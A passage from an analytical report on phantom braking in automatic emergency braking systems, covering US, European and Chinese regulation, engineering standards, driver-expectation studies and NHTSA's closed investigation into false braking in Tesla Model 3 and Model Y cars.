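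The Alliance also thought it unfair for NHTSA to demand more sensitive systems and then treat the resulting false activations as safety defects. It compared false activations to the injuries from early air bags, which NHTSA had reduced by changing the air-bag standard. NHTSA answered that early air bags injured people because they had to inflate with great force to meet the standard. It saw false braking as an engineering failure, more like the air-bag inflators that ruptured and sprayed metal at drivers. Carmakers had already recalled cars for false braking, and NHTSA argued that investigations could account for the circumstances of each case better than a fixed test.

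The comparison with ruptured inflators works for a car that brakes hard for an easily recognised shadow. It works less well for borderline detections, some of which will be false even in a well-designed system. NHTSA said that "excessive" false activations may make a car defective, but did not say how many are excessive.

Drivers will not be able to opt out of AEB either. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow a switch that turns it off, but the agency refused. The standard permits such a switch only in police vehicles, with limited exceptions for situations such as towing and low-speed off-road driving.

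### A rule in limbo

The Alliance went to court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and that it was still on hold in April 2026. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, had said that NHTSA's decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The industry was warning about driver annoyance before the standard took effect, although it had also opposed the false-activation tests.

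The legal deadline for most carmakers is still September 1, 2029, because NHTSA has only proposed its two-year delay. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison justified the proposal by saying the technology had progressed less than expected. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

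The dispute is about how well AEB must perform, not whether cars have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 carmakers in the voluntary commitment now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. In its latest request for data on false braking, NHTSA asks for figures that nobody could provide in 2024.

### Europe and China

Many countries outside the United States base their rules for automatic emergency braking (AEB) on UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, which came into force in January 2020. It requires AEB to work at least between 6 and 37 mph and to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 25 mph. The European Union made AEB compulsory on new cars in July 2024.

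The UN regulation tests false reactions in some situations that the American standard omits, including curved roads and turns. Its early version also prohibited false collision warnings in these tests, even if the car did not brake. Japan objected to this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a 2019 proposal, and pointed out that regulators had taken the test scenarios from a rule for heavy highway vehicles without checking that they suited cars in towns. A supplement that took effect in September 2021 revised the false-reaction tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

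China published its own compulsory standard, GB 39901-2025, on December 31, 2025. SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* reports that the standard replaces a voluntary 2021 standard and takes effect on January 1, 2028. newmobility.news' *China mandates automatic emergency braking, four years after Europe* (2026) reports that the new standard covers passenger cars and light commercial vehicles.

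According to the drafting notes published with the consultation text, the Chinese committee started from the UN regulation and adapted it to Chinese roads. It considered tests involving two-wheelers because they feature in a large share of Chinese crashes. In September 2023 it discussed a 50 mph test, which the UN regulation lacks, and false-response requirements adapted from the 2021 standard. The United States had also proposed raising the test speed that June.

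### Safety ratings and the Teslas without radar

Ratings can influence carmakers more quickly than laws because they affect sales. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tests whether cars travelling at up to 43 mph stop for a stationary vehicle. NHTSA's reply to the petitions reports that the share of tested vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. The increase could come from better detection or from systems braking on weaker evidence, and the test results alone don't show which.

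Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, had no false-activation test when the Automotive Safety Council commented on the American rule, although some newer rating criteria deal with driver acceptance. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) has governed its frontal tests since January 2026. NHTSA had planned to add stricter AEB criteria and a pedestrian test to its own rating programme in the 2026 model year, but postponed them by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

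In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America that had no radar and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA removed the marks on its website that credited the new cars with features such as forward collision warning and AEB, and IIHS withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award from the Model 3. Both bodies' earlier results came from cars with radar, so those results didn't apply to the new cars. Neither body had found that the new cars performed worse.

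IIHS tested a camera-only car and restored the award about a month later. NHTSA eventually restored its marks too. At the time, IIHS tested braking for a stationary car at 12 and 25 mph and ran separate pedestrian tests. Passing was good evidence that the camera-only system could recognise an obstacle and stop. But the tests were not designed to detect false braking at highway speed, which many owners later complained about. A car can therefore deserve its restored rating and still brake needlessly more often than the model it replaced.

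### Faults, and systems that work as designed

Carmakers also follow voluntary engineering standards while they develop a car. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a software bug that sends a false command to the brakes. Engineers following the standard identify each dangerous malfunction and score it for severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (up to 4), and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3).

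The total determines how rigorous the engineering must be. A score of 10 requires the strictest level, D, and scores of 9, 8 and 7 correspond to C, B and A. Below 7, the carmaker's normal quality management is enough. Sudden full braking on a busy highway might score 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10, or level D. A mild loss of speed that almost any driver could correct might score 1, 4 and 1, for a total of 6, so ISO 26262 would require no special safety measures against it, however much it irritated the driver.

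Much phantom braking involves no malfunction in this sense. If a radar cannot measure height and the car brakes for a bridge, every component may be working as its maker intended. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which engineers call a problem with the "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers following the standard must find conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, set criteria for acceptable risk, and test the car against those criteria. They must also look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, usually with a mixture of simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads.

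To show with 95% confidence that dangerous needless braking happens less than once in 100,000 hours, a carmaker needs about 300,000 hours of driving without a single case. An ordinary track test cannot come close to that many hours, so ISO 21448 is much better suited to rare false activations than the two American tests. However, the carmaker chooses the risk criterion, and the standard addresses harm, so a car that often slows gently without need can still meet it if the carmaker has good reason to believe that nobody will get hurt.

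NHTSA considered requiring carmakers to keep records showing they had followed standards like these to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported the idea. Fiat Chrysler argued that a safety standard should be a test of the finished car, and Mitsubishi said nobody could document every false activation in advance. NHTSA kept the track tests instead, but said it could request such records during a defect investigation.

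### How many crashes does AEB prevent?

The best evidence for AEB comes from real-world crashes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) combines data from carmakers and the government, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE analyses. A PARTS study published in January 2025 matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports on 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The vehicles included 168 models from 2015 to 2023, and the reports came from 16 states. The analysis included about 2.1 million crashes, WardsAuto reports.

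Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for earlier models and 52% for newer ones (MITRE, 2025). Cars with pedestrian AEB had only 9% fewer frontal crashes involving people outside vehicles (MITRE, 2025). These results are observational, so differences between the people who buy each kind of car could explain part of the effect. Even so, a reduction of about half across so many vehicles is strong evidence that AEB prevents many rear-end crashes.

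It is much weaker evidence about phantom braking. WardsAuto does not list Tesla among the carmakers that contributed data. More importantly, police reports do not include needless braking that ends without a crash. If another vehicle hits the braking car from behind, police may record an ordinary rear-end crash and blame the following driver.

Some methods can even make false braking look like a benefit. When researchers do not know how far each car has travelled, they often compare the crashes in which it hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Suppose a group of cars without AEB has 100 crashes of each kind, while a similar group with AEB hits the vehicle ahead in 50 crashes and is hit from behind in 100. The estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50%. If needless braking caused the second group to be hit from behind 110 times instead,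 the estimate would rise to about 55%. A study based on mileage avoids this problem, and PARTS has also published one, according to NHTSA's list of its reports.

### What a car could do and still pass

Imagine a car that stops for every target in the American tests and crosses the steel plate without braking. On the highway, it sometimes slows sharply as it approaches a bridge. It could earn top marks in the track tests above, because they do not limit any of the following behaviour:

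- **How often it brakes.** No test sets a maximum number of needless interventions per hour or per thousand miles. Each American false-activation run begins five seconds before the car would reach the plate or the parked cars, so 100 runs amount to only about eight minutes of driving. A car that brakes at random once every 28 hours would have roughly a 0.5% chance of doing so in that time.
- **How hard it brakes.** The American limit of 0.25 g applies only in the two false-activation tests. A car could lose 15 mph in three seconds even there and pass. Under a bridge at 70 mph, no track test would stop it from braking much harder.
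- **How often it repeats the mistake.** Each test run stands alone. A car that brakes at the same bridge every morning, or five times in one drive, gets the same result as a car that does it once.
- **How little it explains.** A driver may never learn what the car thought it saw. The American standard requires a warning before AEB acts in the collision tests, but waives it if adaptive cruise control is on. It doesn't require any explanation after needless braking.

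NHTSA could still investigate such a car and seek a recall if the braking created an unreasonable risk of a crash. Either step is less likely if the slowing is mild and following drivers have time to react, even if it happens on every trip.

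## What drivers expect of a car that brakes for them

A driver whose car slows for the same bridge every morning judges the car by standards that no track test includes. Few people could list those standards before buying a car, but they show up later in complaints, interviews and decisions to leave a feature switched off.

### Two meanings of "expect"

To expect something can mean to predict it or to hold someone to it as a standard. A commuter may expect the 8:15 train to be late, because it usually is, and still expect the railway to run it on time. Likewise, a driver who has gone under a bridge fifty times may predict exactly where the car will brake and still think it should not brake there. The tacit expectations behind drivers' complaints are standards for what the car should do.

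Experience or a clear owner's manual can correct a wrong prediction. Neither helps with braking that the driver correctly predicts and still objects to.

*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS, describes trust as a driver's belief that a system will complete its task as designed. It uses a separate term, compatibility, for how well the automation's behavior matches what the driver thinks it should do. By these definitions, a driver can trust a system completely and still dislike its design.

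Comfort is how the ride feels, and it can be poor even when the braking is necessary. In the simulator study *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, 40 people rode in an automated car that approached a truck from behind, closing at 20 km/h, and pressed a lever to show how much discomfort they felt. The car started braking only 9 metres from the truck and came within 4.2 metres of it. The truck was an actual obstacle in the simulation, and steady braking of about 3 m/s² would have produced that result, so the braking was neither unnecessary nor violent. The researchers expected discomfort because the braking came so late.

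*Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report by Guo, Kedia and colleagues, also treats passenger comfort during braking as something to measure in its own right. A passenger may approve of a very uncomfortable stop that saved a child, yet object to a barely noticeable loss of 10 mph on an empty road.

### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

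*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) is based on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Most had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, a test version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on ordinary streets. The researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media and spoke to them over Zoom. Each person worked through the same questions on screen while the interviewer said little.

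The paper analyses the answers to two questions: whether and why drivers disengage the system, and when the system disengages itself. Neither question mentions phantom braking. Nordhoff sorted the answers into categories and kept those that came up at least five times, including harsh deceleration.

One driver was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car dropped from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly, and a car behind nearly hit it. The driver then avoided the system for about a month. Another had a lot of phantom braking after Tesla switched to cameras alone, and began using the system only when nobody was around. A third felt anxious whenever it happened and turned Autopilot off immediately. A fourth said the car slammed on its brakes on a desert road where the driver could see for ten miles and there were no other cars, and concluded that it could happen at any time.

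These interviews are good evidence of what bothers drivers, but not of how many drivers it bothers. Of the participants, 91% were male, 30% were engineers, and all came from online Tesla communities. They may notice more faults than other owners do, or forgive more.

Some participants wanted earlier braking, not just less of it. One said that 90% of their interventions in FSD Beta were to brake, because they didn't trust the car to brake in time. Another believed the car would stop for slowing traffic but usually braked first because it waited longer than they would have.

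### Five expectations

Five expectations recur in the interviews and in drivers' complaints. The most basic is that **braking should have a reason the driver can see**. Drivers often describe the empty road in detail, as if to rule out any excuse for the braking. A French driver, Ms Peyrache, was hit by another car after hers lost speed on a motorway near Lyon. She told The Connexion that the day was clear and dry, with no cars ahead or beside her (*‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*). She appealed for similar accounts and received more than 600 responses. Eleven drivers in France have since filed a legal complaint over sudden stops (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*).

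Drivers also expect the car to **brake in proportion to the danger**. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's participants said the car slowed much too aggressively for the flashing lights of a distant police car while surrounding traffic kept moving. The police car was a real reason to slow down, so the participant was objecting to how hard the car braked.

**Braking should not surprise the driver behind.** Drivers worry about being hit and about how other people will react. The owner of a 2024 Honda CR-V told NHTSA that the car repeatedly braked with nothing in front of it, and called this very dangerous for vehicles behind. One Tesla driver switched the system off whenever someone followed closely, fearing either a collision or the other driver's anger. Other participants were embarrassed by the car's mistakes because people outside would assume a human had made them.

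Drivers also expect that **the car will not repeat a mistake at the same harmless spot**. A human driver who brakes for a shadow will probably recognise it the next day. One Tesla driver switched Autopilot off at one freeway corner because the map there was wrong, then switched it on again afterwards. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes cars that braked on motorways because they misread a 70 km/h sign meant for an exit, or a low limit on a parallel road. The signs are fixed, so a commuter may meet the same error twice a day.

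Finally, drivers expect **their own actions to override the car's**. Carmakers say a driver's input usually overrides the system, according to Brussels Signal, but in many cars the driver must cancel braking that has already started. Another CR-V owner complained to NHTSA that when the brakes came on at random, the driver could do nothing.

Many accounts support the expectations about empty roads and cars close behind, but fewer support the one about repeated mistakes, perhaps because many drivers who complain have had only one frightening event.

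### Feeling safe when the car does the wrong thing

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed 99 of the same interviews. They wanted to know whether drivers felt safe when the car did what they had reason to want, such as slowing in time for a stop sign. Software searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks that appeared close to words about safety or trust. The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car's behaviour had matched the driver's reasons. For braking, they counted:

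| What the driver expressed | Braking matched the driver's reasons | Braking did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 19 | 7 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 21 |
| Trusted the system | 8 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 5 |

None of the drivers who felt unsafe described braking that matched their reasons. But in 7 of the 28 safety remarks about unwanted braking, the driver felt safe anyway. One said they felt very safe because they kept a foot almost always on the accelerator, ready to override any sudden braking. That driver predicted the fault and objected to it, but a survey that measured only felt safety would have counted them as satisfied.

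The table counts passages, not people, and the method obscures some of the distinctions it is meant to study. The search treated "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so it can't distinguish someone who found the ride pleasant from someone who relied on the system. People also tend to call braking unsafe because they didn't want it, which could explain much of the pattern in the table. The seven exceptions are harder to explain this way, and they show that expectation and felt safety don't always go together.

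### What people do when the brakes come on

A driver who counts on overriding the car may be overconfident. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator built from a shortened Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. A Level 2 system drove the car along a country road at up to 100 km/h (62 mph). A vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed. As the car was about to pass it, the emergency braking system mistook the turning vehicle for an obstacle in its path, gave a collision warning and began braking to a standstill. The driver could see a truck following in the mirror, and could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

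Only seven drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Nine put a foot on it but never pressed it, seven pressed the brake, and nine didn't move their foot at all. The researchers suggest that braking in an emergency is a habit built up over years, whereas almost nobody has practised accelerating during a collision warning.

Some drivers did not override the braking even after reading how to do it. Half of the drivers had experience with driver assistance and had just read a sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to override it. Six of these 16 did nothing, compared with three of the 16 novices, but the difference was not significant. Because the same people had both the experience and the sheet, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It still gives reason to doubt that a paragraph in a manual gives drivers effective control.

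Even successful overrides came late. The seven drivers took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. In that time, braking at the simulator's rate of 5 m/s² slows a car by about 21 mph, so the truck driver would already have had to react.

The experiment probably makes drivers look more helpless than they would be on an empty road. The turning vehicle gave them a plausible reason for the braking, so some may have believed the car was right to brake. Tesla owners who complained to NHTSA often did press the accelerator, typically in milder events with no emergency stop. All participants were between 24 and 46, so the results don't cover older drivers, who tend to react more slowly.

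*Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) looks at the road user behind the braking car. Berge herself rode a stationary bicycle while wearing a virtual-reality headset, following an automated car past 16 pedestrian crossings, half of which had someone waiting. She did this four times, and the car's braking errors differed each time. In the most cautious setting, the car stopped for every pedestrian and at six of the eight empty crossings.

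She stopped whenever the car stopped, whether or not anyone was waiting, and began to brake 1.0 to 1.6 seconds after it did. At nearly 30 km/h, she travelled 8 to 13 metres in that time. When the car wrongly drove past a pedestrian, she rode on too.

The experiment had only one rider, who helped to design it, so it can't show how cyclists behave in general. But it does illustrate why drivers worry about the car behind. A follower may treat braking ahead as information about the road, so false braking can mislead them. Berge and colleagues suggest that if false stops are frequent, followers might eventually learn to ignore the brake lights, which would be dangerous when the hazard is real. Their own rider, however, kept stopping.

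### False alarms and disuse

In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave researchers terms for the ways people use automation badly. Nordhoff and De Winter use one of these terms, disuse, for a driver who leaves automation off although it would improve performance and safety. Later studies have linked disuse to false alarms, low perceived reliability and drivers' confidence in their own skill. Switching off a system that is working badly may be sensible, so not every switched-off feature is a case of disuse.

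False alarms affect drivers strongly because real emergencies are rare. If the owner of the hypothetical car that brakes for nothing once every 28 hours drives an hour a day and needs AEB once in ten years, the owner will experience about 130 needless interventions for each useful one. An engineer who counts a missed hazard as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop would consider that a good tradeoff, but the owner may drive for years without seeing any benefit.

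When drivers in the Tesla interviews stopped using the automation, they usually did so for a limited time or only in certain situations. They stopped for a month, until the next software update, or whenever another car was close behind. Passengers also influenced use. One driver's wife would not accept FSD Beta while she was in the car because its movements were harsh and came without warning.

Drivers seem to switch off AEB less readily. Between August and October 2023, observers for Cox and colleagues checked the settings of cars customers had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC. Of 2,384 cars, only 293 had a front crash prevention setting that drivers could change and that stayed changed after a restart. AEB was on in 93% of those 293. Owners had switched off the whole crash prevention system in 14% of the Ford F-150 pickups, but Ford allows this partly because equipment such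 as a snow plough can be fitted to the front, so annoyance may not explain every case.

Surveys give higher figures. Automotive Fleet reports an Erie Insurance survey in which 17% of drivers whose cars had AEB said they turned it off. The British road-safety charity Brake found that 35% of respondents had switched off at least one safety feature, though this could have been a lane or speed warning rather than AEB. The dealership and survey results may both be right, because an inspection records the setting on one day, while a survey can also count drivers who turned AEB off once or who turn it off on certain trips.

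A high activation rate is weak evidence that drivers are content, because most newer cars in the dealership study either did not let drivers switch AEB off or switched it on again at every start. Lane departure systems, which drivers can usually still disable, better show how design affects use. An earlier study in the same area found them on in 51% of cars in 2016, compared with 87% in 2023. Over those years, carmakers fitted more systems that steer the car back instead of only warning the driver, and many replaced beeps with vibration. They also moved many of the switches into settings menus, and systems with a menu setting were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Some drivers evidently found the newer systems more acceptable, but others may not have bothered to look for the switch.

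### Three cases that test the list

Suppose a car brakes hard beside a parked van, and a second later a child runs out from behind the van. The driver could see only the van when the braking began, yet almost any driver would want the car to brake then. So drivers can't be expecting a car to brake only for hazards they have already seen.

The interviews suggest a looser expectation, that the car should have a reason drivers can recognise when they look, or accept once someone has shown it to them. One driver whose Tesla swerved violently saved the dashcam video and went back to check for a person they might have missed. The driver concluded that there had been no reason for the swerve only after finding nobody. Another said that unexplained steering wiggles made them wonder whether a cat had run out. Both drivers were willing to believe that the car had detected something they had not.

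If the child steps back behind the van instead, the driver may never learn why the car braked and may count the stop against the system. The case is also a reason to limit the driver's authority. If the driver presses the accelerator because the road looks clear, an override that always works will cancel the braking that would have saved the child.

The second case is a real complaint, though its account is unverified. The owner of a Honda Accord reports that the car suddenly brakes at two places in town where a bridge casts a dark shadow across the road. NHTSA's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026), number 11721817, says that a car behind nearly hit the Accord at one of these places. The owner adds that Honda wanted hundreds of dollars for a diagnosis at the local dealership.

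This owner can predict the braking and blames a shadow, but still objects that a shadow is no reason to brake and that following drivers, who cannot predict it, are at risk. This suggests that drivers object to more than surprise. The repetition makes the complaint worse, but also makes the fault easier to investigate, since a technician could drive to the same bridge. The owner may be wrong about the shadow, because a radar echo from the bridge could have the same effect, but the objection would still stand.

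The third case is less clear-cut. In complaint 11612842, also unverified, the owner of a nearly new 2024 Honda CR-V told NHTSA about three highway events. Traffic ahead slowed quickly, and the driver braked firmly but gradually. The car then stopped abruptly with about one and a half car lengths to spare. In two of the events, the car behind swerved onto the shoulder. In one, the driver let the car roll forward and touched the brake again, and the system jerked it to another stop.

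The driver could see a real reason to brake. The complaint is that the car braked too hard, surprised the driver behind, and overrode its own driver, who was already dealing with the problem. Because there was a hazard, this is not phantom braking in the strict sense, and a count of false activations might well omit it.

The system may have had grounds to intervene. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph is 30 metres from stopped traffic and its driver brakes at 2.5 m/s². At that rate the car needs 36 metres to stop, so software that assumes constant braking will predict a crash. But if the driver plans to press harder after one second and brake at 4 m/s², the car will stop with 3 metres to spare. The software cannot detect that plan. The American AEB standard requires cars to add braking when a driver brakes too lightly, so a rule that the driver's action always prevails would conflict with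 the law.

That defence has a weakness here, because a system that intervenes only at the last moment should stop the car very close to the vehicle ahead. The owner reported a gap of one and a half car lengths, or about 7 metres. If that estimate is correct, the system braked earlier or harder than it needed to. In response to other complaints, Honda has argued that customers misunderstood the system. This owner's complaint does not record the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead or the pressure on the brake pedal, all of which would be needed to settle the matter.

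## The Tesla complaints, from first trend to closed investigation

Many complaints about the same cars can reveal a pattern that a single complaint cannot. In its Tesla investigation, PE22002, NHTSA had hundreds of complaints and later Tesla's own data. The investigation ran from February 2022 to June 2026 and covered model year 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

### Complaints before Tesla dropped radar

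Drivers of many makes had complained about needless braking years earlier. For *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 440,999 complaints that NHTSA received between October 2015 and May 1, 2021. They kept the 1,141 that contained phrases such as "adaptive cruise control" or "emergency braking system". They used a language model to pick out the passages that described causes and effects, then sorted the complaints by hand.

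False alarms, in which the car suddenly braked with nothing on the road, caused 17.3% of the complaints, or about 200, and failures to respond to a real danger caused 13.1%. Among complaints about emergency braking systems, the shares were 45.3% and 13.5%. But the failures to respond had worse results. The researchers most often linked them to a collision (46 complaints), whereas they most often linked false alarms to hard braking (85).

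The study probably undercounts phantom braking. If a driver blamed a shadow, the researchers classed the cause as a recognition error instead of a false alarm. They also missed any driver who wrote only that the car "braked for no reason", because that phrase was not among their search terms. They trained a second model to recognise complaints about driver assistance, and it scored almost 99%. However, they had used the search terms to label the correct answers, so a model could score well just by learning those terms.

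Complaints also reflect what people are inclined to blame, and few people write to a regulator to report their own mistake. Human factors, such as drivers misunderstanding a system, made up 48.1% of the problems in the research papers that Ayoub and colleagues reviewed, but only 1.2% of the causes in the complaints. Researchers may have the opposite bias, since specialists in driver behaviour tend to study drivers.

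About 145 of the complaints concerned Autopilot. Their most common causes were failure to respond (21.4%) and inattentive driving (19.3%), and false alarms were not among the top five. The data end just before Tesla stopped fitting radar, so they provide a baseline for the company, but a rough one, because some Tesla owners' complaints may have been counted under adaptive cruise control.

### How the trend came to light

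A month before Tesla dropped radar in May 2021, Musk called it one of the last "crutches" he wanted to do away with, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Electrek reproduced Tesla's announcement that, without radar, Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, would work only up to 75 mph and with a longer minimum following distance.

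The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022) counted 34 complaints in the 22 months before November 2021 and 107 in the three months that followed. November alone accounted for 51, according to Tesla North's *Tesla ‘Phantom Braking’ Complaints to NHTSA Have Increased Lately* (2022). The rise began days after Tesla recalled a version of its Full Self-Driving software for needless braking. The timing fits a real fault in the camera-only cars, but the recall may also have prompted owners of other Teslas to complain by making them aware that NHTSA wanted to hear about the problem.

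The Post looked at Teslas from the four most recent model years. Of the 189 complaints about them since November, 107 concerned phantom braking. So did 20 of the 22 complaints about the 2022 Model 3, although a car that new has had little time to develop other faults.

The complaints often described two-lane roads with a large truck approaching in the opposite lane. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022), a third of the slowdowns happened on such roads. This scene is difficult for the software. If both vehicles are travelling at 60 mph, a truck 160 metres away will arrive in three seconds, and an error of just over one degree in its direction would make the software place it in the car's lane. Human drivers hardly think about such a truck because they assume it will stay on its side.

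In one case the car had detected a real object. Luis Fernandez, who drove for Uber in San Francisco, said that his 2022 Model Y slowed from 25 to 15 mph when a plastic bag blew in front of it. He knew the bag didn't matter. Better object detection would have helped him only if it could also distinguish a bag from something worth braking for.

Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that phantom braking happens when developers set the decision threshold badly. He added that other companies cross-check several types of sensor.

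Ben Morris, who had owned three Teslas, gave the most useful comparison in the article. He said his 2017 Model X had very rarely braked for no reason, while his 2021 Model Y did it every day. He is only one driver, but he judged both cars, so differences in how readily people complain can't explain the contrast. The roads could explain part of it, because he mainly drove the newer car on two-lane highways.

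Tesla also had many more such complaints than other carmakers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That comparison is weaker because the counts are not adjusted for how many cars each company had on the road or how much their owners used cruise control.

Electrek reported the rise in complaints before the Post did, but the Post's article reached far more people. In the two weeks after it appeared, NHTSA received about 250 complaints, or around 125 a week, compared with about eight a week over the previous three months.

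NHTSA opened its investigation on February 16, 2022, citing 354 complaints over nine months and an estimated 416,000 cars. It listed the complaint numbers, which appear to be assigned to complaints of all kinds in the order NHTSA receives them, so they show roughly when each one arrived. The 354 are spread over a range of about 31,400 numbers, but 215 of them (about 61%) fall within the last 1,290, or 4% of the range, equivalent to some 11 days of the nine months.

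When NHTSA closed the case, it gave slightly different figures of 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the investigation. It did not explain why the latter total had dropped from 354 to 314. It may have removed duplicates, or complaints that did not fit its later definition of the defect.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA had 758 complaints by May 4, 2022, when it sent Tesla a first set of questions. Tesla had until June 20 to answer, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*.

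Several of NHTSA's questions covered things that no track test measures. The agency asked how many miles each car had driven with the driver-assistance system on, which would have let it calculate needless braking per thousand miles. It also asked how Tesla had tested the cars around metal bridges, shadow patterns and glare from the horizon. Tesla had to state how far a driver must press the accelerator to cancel the braking, and to assess reports that the fault recurred within the same drive or after a restart.

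NHTSA sent a second letter on July 11, 2024. An earlier version, dated May 30, was probably a draft, since it still had a placeholder for the investigator's name (NHTSA, 2024). The July letter left out the earlier version's request for a chart plotting the cumulative number of affected cars against software release dates, which could have shown whether the problem stopped spreading after particular updates.

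In its July letter, NHTSA asked about 148 clips that had been classed as false slowdowns in an investigation described in Tesla's earlier answers. For each clip, it wanted the peak and average deceleration, how long the braking lasted, and the car's speed before and after. The clips can't be used to calculate an error rate because the letter doesn't include the total number reviewed. But reviewers with access to the recordings also concluded that the braking was false, so drivers were not always overlooking a real hazard.

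In the same letter, NHTSA requested data on Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2023 and 2024 for comparison. It later extended Tesla's deadline for the incident data and the measurements from the clips to October 11, 2024. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024), Tesla had to retrieve archived data and review individual incident records by hand.

A week before that deadline, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer secret permanently. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to improve their own software, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The first concern is reasonable for descriptions of how the software works. It is less clear how a competitor would benefit from knowing how sharply a Tesla slowed in 148 false alarms, and an outsider would need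 those figures to check NHTSA's judgment of the hazard.

### How NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, without requiring anything of Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars, probably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the case opened. The closing summary includes these totals:

| | Reports to NHTSA | Reports to Tesla | Total without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
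| All incidents | 1,182 | 25,731 | 25,900 |
| Crashes or fires | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injuries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sets of reports have 1,013 in common. NHTSA had enclosed copies of its first 758 complaints with the 2022 letter, and Tesla may have added them to its own count, so the overlap doesn't show that about 1,000 owners complained twice.

The total of 25,900 counts reports rather than cars, so dividing it by 695,000 does not give the share of cars affected. NHTSA had told Tesla to count each incident in a car separately, and to count a complaint and a dealer's report of the same incident as two reports. The summary also has an entry of 3,547, labelled only as a count of unique vehicle identification numbers. If all the reports came from those 3,547 cars, they averaged about seven each. But NHTSA did not explain the entry, and it may cover only some of the reports,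 so the share of cars affected remains unknown.

NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case. Tesla had released two software updates, in February and March 2022, to address unexpected slowing. Reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the slowing had not reduced the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. NHTSA concluded that there was a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

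NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no safety defect exists, and that it could act later if circumstances warranted. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency closed the case because the hazard was low and incidents had dropped. NHTSA did not conclude that the cars had braked correctly, and it acknowledged that the events had worried drivers.

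Severity seems to have mattered much more than the number of reports. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). It acted on just over 50 reports, but these included a series of crashes.

### How dangerous is a loss of 15 mph?

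A simple calculation gives an idea of the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) in two seconds, in the middle of the range that NHTSA described as typical. That is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², or about 0.34 g. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then slows in exactly the same way. The follower is going faster than the car in front during the delay, so the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay, or about 10 metres.

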